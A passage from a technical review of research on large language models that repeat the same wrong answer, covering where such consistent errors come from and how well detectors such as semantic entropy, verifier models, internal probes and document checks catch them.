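| Tan and colleagues | One at temperature 0 and 15 at temperature 0.5 | All 16 mean the same |
| Darshan and colleagues | Three | At least two match |
| Liew and colleagues | Five at temperature 1 | The answers are highly consistent |

Even the strictest of these definitions includes some errors where the model is uncertain. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2. Fifteen samples would all be wrong only 3.5% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all fifteen are wrong 40% of the time. The three-answer definition is looser. If a model gives one wrong answer half the time and various other answers the rest of the time, that error will count as repeated in half of all attempts.

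By this loose definition, repeated answers made up 59% to 77% of the errors of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1), depending on the model and question collection, but only 16% to 30% of the errors of a fourth model, Dream. When Darshan and colleagues required each answer to entail the other, instead of matching answers by shared words, the range fell to between 20% and 56% for the first three models and between 7% and 20% for Dream. Whether most errors are consistent can therefore depend on the matching method. The count also includes some repeated refusals, such as Llama replying three times that it couldn't determine the religion of St George's Cathedral, though these were rare for LLaDA and Dream.

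Tan and colleagues counted errors on TriviaQA and SciQ, a collection of science questions, for nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

The consistent errors in larger models aren't necessarily the same ones that smaller models make. A larger model may concentrate more probability on its first choice, which would make some scattered errors consistent while other errors disappeared. Faulty reference answers could also keep the number of consistent errors high, because a model that reliably gives the correct answer would be marked wrong every time. When Tan and colleagues reviewed 300 of their automatic labels by hand, only one disagreed with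 the human label, but comparing an answer with its reference can't show that the reference is wrong.

### Where they come from

The most obvious source of consistent false answers is misconceptions in the training data, such as the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tried to measure how often a model's errors come from false knowledge rather than other causes. They tested what a model knew with separate questions, sampled its answers repeatedly, and assigned each error to one of four types. In ScientistQA, one of their collections, a model chooses between two scientists based on clues.

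| Type of error | What goes wrong | TriviaQA | ScientistQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned something false | 47.6% | 5.4% |
| Missing knowledge | The model hasn't learned the answer | 37.4% | 43.0% |
| Distraction | The model knows the answer, but the question triggers a stronger association | 11.2% | 34.7% |
| Unstable inference | Several answers or lines of reasoning compete about equally | 2.4% | 15.3% |

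The premise about scattered answers fits errors labeled as missing knowledge or unstable inference, which together account for only about 40% of the errors on TriviaQA. The two columns aren't strictly comparable because the rules for assigning errors differed between collections. Tong and colleagues also warn that the labels describe visible patterns and don't establish causes.

GPT-4 kept crediting a non-existent operations-research textbook to the people who wrote a real one, probably because of distraction. Tong and colleagues give an example of distraction in which a model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart from two clues: the musician recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model picks him anyway, perhaps because its training data linked him more strongly with Warner Bros.

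To test whether the frequency of an association can have this effect, they invented 50 pairs of people and trained three existing models on facts about them. The two people in each pair shared four facts and differed in a fifth. The researchers varied how much more often the training text linked one of the shared facts to one person than to the other. In all three models, greater imbalance shifted later answers towards the person who appeared with that fact more often. The preference score rose from 0.03 to 0.23 for Qwen2.5, from near 0 to 0.06 for Llama 3.2, and from 0.01 to 0.56 for Ministral 3. A score of 0.56 would multiply the odds of a one-token name by about 1.8. The experiment shows that repetition in training can make a model favour one answer, but not how often that preference becomes strong enough for every sample to agree.

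A third possible source is the model's own output during later training. Reasoning models usually go through reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, software grades the answer, and training makes the text of successful attempts more likely. Because the grade depends only on the final answer, training also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning of a successful attempt. For example, a model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and still earn the full reward for naming the right mountain.

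Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested this on six open models in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. They used GPT-4.1-mini to find false statements in successful attempts and turn each into a multiple-choice question whose options were the false statement and three other wrong answers. They then measured how often the model chose its own false statement just before the attempt was reinforced and, on average, at later points in training.

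| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Choosing a false statement from a rewarded attempt | +4.83 percentage points |
| Choosing a false statement about questions not used in training | +0.17 points |
| Choosing "none of the above" when a rewarded false statement is an option | −7.23 points |

On TriviaQA, the models memorised false statements nearly as strongly when they had corrected them in the same attempt as when they had not. The effect was larger for harder questions and persisted through a second round of training. A common safeguard, which penalises a model for drifting too far from its starting point, reduced the effect by only about half a point.

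The effect is modest, at five percentage points, and choosing an option from a list is different from producing it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal note this caveat, but they also found that the models gave the false statements a higher probability as free text. They didn't measure whether repeated samples agreed more often. If the effect carries over to ordinary questions, it would weaken both signals, because the model would repeat the false statement more often and reject it less often when asked about it.

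The popularity of the subject does not seem to explain which errors repeat. Darshan and colleagues used popularity to predict whether a false answer would be repeated, and got an AUC of 0.41, below chance.

### How four kinds of detector cope

Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one, all the wrong answers were consistent errors, and in the other, none were. The two sets contained equal numbers of wrong answers and equal numbers of right ones. These are the average AUCs over the four models and both question collections:

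| Detector | What it uses | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Direct question | Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings over ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Trained probe | Internal activations, with labelled examples from the same collection | 0.91 | 0.81 |

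Semantic entropy drops from second place to last, almost entirely because of how consistent errors are defined. If the only errors in the test set are ones on which all the samples agreed, an agreement score will give nearly all of them its best possible value. Right answers can at best tie with that value, so the AUC can't be much above 0.5, and it falls below 0.5 if the model sometimes varies its right answers. The other three rows are more informative because those detectors don't measure agreement, yet all of them also did worse on consistent errors.

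The overall AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs for the two kinds of error. If a share $w$ of the wrong answers are consistent errors, and both test sets use comparable right answers, then

$$\text{AUC} = w\,\text{AUC}_{\text{consistent}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{inconsistent}}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.52 on consistent errors and 0.92 on the others. The overall AUC is therefore 0.84 if a fifth of the errors are consistent and 0.72 if half are. This means an agreement score can get worse as models improve, because the errors it could detect disappear first.

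Darshan and colleagues faced the same circularity. Their agreement score had an AUC between 0.34 and 0.55 on repeated errors and between 0.80 and 0.96 on varying ones, but it correlated almost perfectly with the statistic they had used to separate the two groups. They therefore kept the groups fixed and instead measured how much the wording of the full replies differed and how far apart the replies' embeddings were. Repeated errors were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and question collection, with AUCs lower by 0.13 to 0.29 for wording and 0.08 to 0.26 for embedding distance.

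These measures still came from the same three replies that defined the groups. For LLaDA, the researchers collected 18 replies to each of 150 questions, then used nine to assign the groups and the other nine to score them. The gap held up on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but nearly vanished on PopQA, where it was 0.07 for wording and 0.02 for embeddings. With only 50 questions per collection, the PopQA result could be due to chance.

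Their strictest test did not compare replies. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over many steps, so a researcher can record when each word became fixed and how confident the model was at the time. A detector trained on these records reached an AUC of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors. It did worse on these than on varying errors in all six tests, though the difference was statistically significant in only four. Repeated errors are thus harder to detect but still leave some trace inside the model.

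### What a direct question adds

In tests by Tan and colleagues, the direct question detected consistent errors better than chance, but its AUC was 0.12 lower than for other errors. It therefore fails on some of the same items as the agreement score. Across the four models, its AUC for consistent errors ranged from 0.68 to 0.75 on TriviaQA and from 0.53 to 0.66 on the science questions.

The tests by Liew and colleagues are less favourable to the direct question. Their subset contains both right and wrong answers that a model repeated consistently, from two Llama models and three question collections. On this subset, the direct question averaged 0.60 and the black-box version of semantic entropy averaged 0.65. The order is probably reversed because their filter left some variation among the five answers, which semantic entropy could use.

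Liew and colleagues conclude that standard methods fail on stubborn errors, but their own figures suggest a smaller effect. The same two methods averaged 0.62 and 0.69 on the full collections, only 0.03 and 0.04 higher than on the subset, so they were already weak detectors for these models. This may be partly because the labels came from an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answer.

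None of these researchers report testing a combined score on consistent errors, but part of the result follows from arithmetic. Let $D$ be the direct-question score, $A$ the agreement score and $C$ their plain average. Take a right answer $i$ and a consistent error $j$, whose agreement score is 1. Then

$$C_i - C_j = \frac{D_i - D_j}{2} - \frac{1 - A_i}{2}$$

The second term can only lower the right answer's position, so whenever the combined score ranks the right answer first, the direct question alone does too. On consistent errors, the plain average can therefore never have a higher AUC than the direct question alone, and it will often have a lower one, because true answers lose points when they vary. Agreement still helps catch other errors, but a user who worries mainly about consistent ones should look separately at the direct-question score of answers with perfect agreement.

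### Why a better agreement formula won't help

Researchers have proposed many formulas for turning a set of answers into an agreement score, and a better formula might expose consistent errors. Xue and colleagues estimated how much room for improvement there is. They collected ten answers per question at temperature 1 and used an entailment model to score every pair, producing a ten-by-ten table. Semantic entropy, average pairwise disagreement, and several more elaborate scores can all be computed from this table.

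They then trained a small graph neural network, a type suited to data about connections between pairs of things, on labelled tables to find the best function it could. On fresh data from three models and two question collections, it barely beat the best of the existing scores. The simple score that came closest varied, but the plain average of disagreement was among those that did consistently well.

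The network only approximates the true ceiling, since more training data or a different design might find a better function. For fully consistent errors, though, the limit is clear without an experiment. Ten answers of "baseball" would fill the table with values close to 1, and so would ten answers of "football". No formula can tell the two tables apart, because they record only whether the answers match. Detecting these errors requires information from outside the table.

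### Consulting a second model

Xue and colleagues get that information from another model, called the verifier. It answers the same question ten times, and the entailment model compares its answers with the first model's. If the verifier always gave the right answer, the average match between the two sets would estimate how often the first model is right. Real verifiers make mistakes, but adding one improved the estimated ceiling even when the verifier was weaker than the first model.

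Because a large verifier is expensive to run, they use it only when the first model's answers leave room for doubt:

1. Software calculates the average disagreement among the first model's ten answers.
2. If it is below a lower threshold, the detector accepts the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, the detector flags the answer.
3. For anything in between, the verifier answers the question, and the detector flags the original answer if the two models disagree too much.

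With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, averaged over the models that it checked, the results were as follows:

| Question collection | Largest gain in AUC | Questions sent to the verifier for 70% of the gain | For 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 72.0% |

The gain is substantial for a black-box method, but the saving in computation is fairly small because getting nearly all of the benefit requires sending about three-quarters or more of the questions to the verifier. Relative to the original consistency check, the extra computation is roughly the share of questions sent multiplied by the ratio of the verifier's size to the original model's. For example, using a 70-billion-parameter verifier to check a 7-billion-parameter model on 78.5% of questions adds nearly eight times the computation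 of the original check. The method also needs a few hundred labelled questions to set the thresholds.

The detector misses consistent errors because it accepts answers with high agreement as safe. Suppose the lower threshold is a disagreement of 0.1. LLaDA's three answers about Masahito Noto have a disagreement of about 0, so the detector would accept "baseball" in the second step without sending the question to the verifier.

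A user can close this gap by setting the lower threshold to 0, so that the verifier also checks every answer the first model gives consistently. The system then skips the verifier only for the most scattered answers, which it flags without a check. If the first model rarely varies its answers, the verifier would have to run almost every time.

### When the second model makes the same mistake

Even a verifier that sees every question will miss an error it shares with the model it checks. Two models trained on similar web pages may have learned the same myths. Both can probably also name the author of the famous textbook that an invented title resembles, so they may attribute the invented title to the same person. In these cases, the second model's agreement is not independent evidence that the answer is true.

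The available counts suggest that different models share few consistent errors. Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. The figure covers one pair of models from different companies and excludes cases where Llama gave the same wrong answer only some of the time.

Darshan and colleagues put 600 identical questions to LLaDA and Dream. LLaDA gave a repeated false answer to 275 of them. On those questions, Dream's three answers fell into these groups:

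| Dream's answers | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one was right | 27 | 10% |
| All wrong, with at least two alike | 67 | 24% |
| All wrong and all different | 181 | 66% |

Dream was therefore almost never in a position to correct LLaDA, but it would often have contradicted it. A verifier doesn't need to know the right answer to expose an error as long as it is wrong in a different way. Only the 67 questions in the middle row could have produced firm agreement on a falsehood, and the counts don't show how often the two models repeated the same one. Partial matches are possible in the last row too. Asked for Charles Dickens's final, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while one of Dream's three different answers was also *Bleak House*. (The right answer is *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*.)

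The same figures show a drawback of relying on disagreement. A verifier that contradicts false answers out of ignorance will also contradict many true ones. This is a particular problem for obscure references, since a second model may never have learned who wrote a real paper that the first model attributes correctly. A strong verifier reduces this problem but would be more expensive.

### Checking the reasoning

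When a model writes out its reasoning, the reasoning can be compared across attempts as well as the final answers. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, give an example in which a small reasoning model is asked where a company founded by a Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four answers were New York, which was wrong, and each of the three was based on a different company. One attempt named Smith Barney, another considered Procter & Gamble before settling on "Smith & Nance", and a third named the advertising firm Ogilvy.

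Their detector, RACE, uses a small trained model to reduce each chain of reasoning to its essential steps. It then adds four scores with equal weight:

- how strongly the steps of the main attempt contradict the reasoning in the other attempts
- how widely the final answers vary in meaning
- how poorly the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers
- what share of the names in the original reasoning are missing from the shortened version, as a sign of speculation

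Wang and colleagues report that RACE performed best overall among the methods they compared. It should work best when a model reaches a common guess, such as New York, through different reasoning each time. But if the model has learned a myth along with the usual explanation for it, both the reasoning and the answer will be consistent. Questions about who wrote a paper involve little reasoning to compare. Correct answers can also have several valid derivations, so varied reasoning doesn't always indicate an error. RACE also requires an interface that returns the reasoning as well as the answer.

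### Signals from inside the model

Of the detectors Tan and colleagues compared, the probe was best at catching consistent errors. It is a small network trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether the model's answer is right. Its AUC was 0.81 when it was trained on labelled examples from the same question collection it was tested on, and 0.75 when it was trained on trivia and tested on science, or the other way round.

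They improved on this by also feeding the question and answer to a second model and training another probe on that model's activations. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. On consistent errors, this raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.86 within a collection and from 0.75 to 0.83 across collections. The second model reads the answer once instead of generating ten of its own, so the method takes little enough compute to check every answer, including the confident ones that the two-stage method leaves unchecked.

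Access to the first model's activations may not be necessary. For consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, a probe on its own activations scored 0.825, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B's activations scored 0.874, and the two together scored 0.879. In principle, a user could therefore check a closed commercial model's text with an open model and a set of labelled answers. However, these scores cover errors by only one model on one collection of questions. Among verifiers of similar size, one from a different family scored about 0.01 higher than one from the same family. This fits the idea that related models share more errors, but the difference is too small to prove it.

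Liew and colleagues look for a different internal trace. They reason that a model's parameters support a well-established fact in many overlapping ways, while they support a memorised error only narrowly, so a small disturbance should have more effect on the error. Their method, EPGS, works as follows:

1. The model answers the question, and software picks out the main name in the answer.
2. The software calculates the gradient $g$, which describes how training would adjust the last block of the network to make that name more likely.
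3. It adds a little random noise to the numerical representation of the question and calculates the gradient again, giving $g'$.
4. The score is $\lVert g\rVert\,(1-\cos(g,g'))$. It is high when the first gradient is large and the noise changes its direction.

On consistently repeated answers, EPGS averaged an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for semantic entropy and 0.60 for the direct question. It had the highest AUC in all six tests, although its lead was only 0.005 in one of them. The amount of noise also matters more than Liew and colleagues suggest. They describe fluctuations of less than 2%, but their AUC for Llama 2 on the full SQuAD collection ranges from 0.69 to 0.80 depending on the noise setting.

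A more basic problem is that models may also memorise rare true facts narrowly, so EPGS could flag those too. Liew and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it acceptable caution where errors have serious consequences. For references, the author question already leads to rejecting real but little-known papers, and EPGS would probably add to this. The method also needs gradients, which rules out closed models.

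To detect errors caused by distraction, Tong and colleagues remove the most influential keyword from the question and measure how the model's preference between two candidate answers changes. If the keyword misled the model, removing it should shift the preference toward the right answer. If the model was already right, removing the keyword should leave it with little preference for either answer. A classifier trained on these changes had an AUC of 0.91 on ScientistQA questions whose facts the model had demonstrably learned, but 0.79 on the full collection, where more of the errors came from missing knowledge. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.59 and 0.58 on the same two sets. Keyword removal can't recover an answer the model never learned, so it is less useful for detecting misconceptions.

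### Outside evidence

Every method so far depends on what one or two models have learned. Comparing the answer with a document avoids this, because a model's confidence in a false answer does not affect the document. This comparison is very effective when the document contains the fact in question. On ScientistQA, Tong and colleagues gave an evidence checker called MiniCheck the scientists' full profiles, and its AUC was 0.81 or 0.99, depending on the version, compared with 0.53 for semantic entropy. Evidence is of little use when the error lies in a calculation. On a collection of arithmetic word problems, MiniCheck scored between 0.51 and 0.56, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.79.

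Those profiles were close to ideal evidence. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic comparison, in which the checkers had to find their own documents in a source such as Wikipedia. Detectors based on the model's behaviour were tested on the same freshly generated answers. Neither approach was better in every case. They tended to catch different errors, and simple combinations of the two consistently did best.

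Combined scores need signals that fail on different questions, and it is easier to explain why a search and a consistency check would do so than why two signals from the same model would. A search can fail because the right document is missing or hard to find, which has little to do with how often the model repeats an answer. Both can still fail on a popular myth, since the search may return the same pages the model learned it from.

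Invented items are a different problem, because no source lists the papers that don't exist. A checker has to treat an empty search as evidence that the item was invented, which is reasonable only if the source searched is nearly complete. Web search was close to complete for the computer-science titles of 2023. Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence that a minor local official or an unpublished manuscript doesn't exist.
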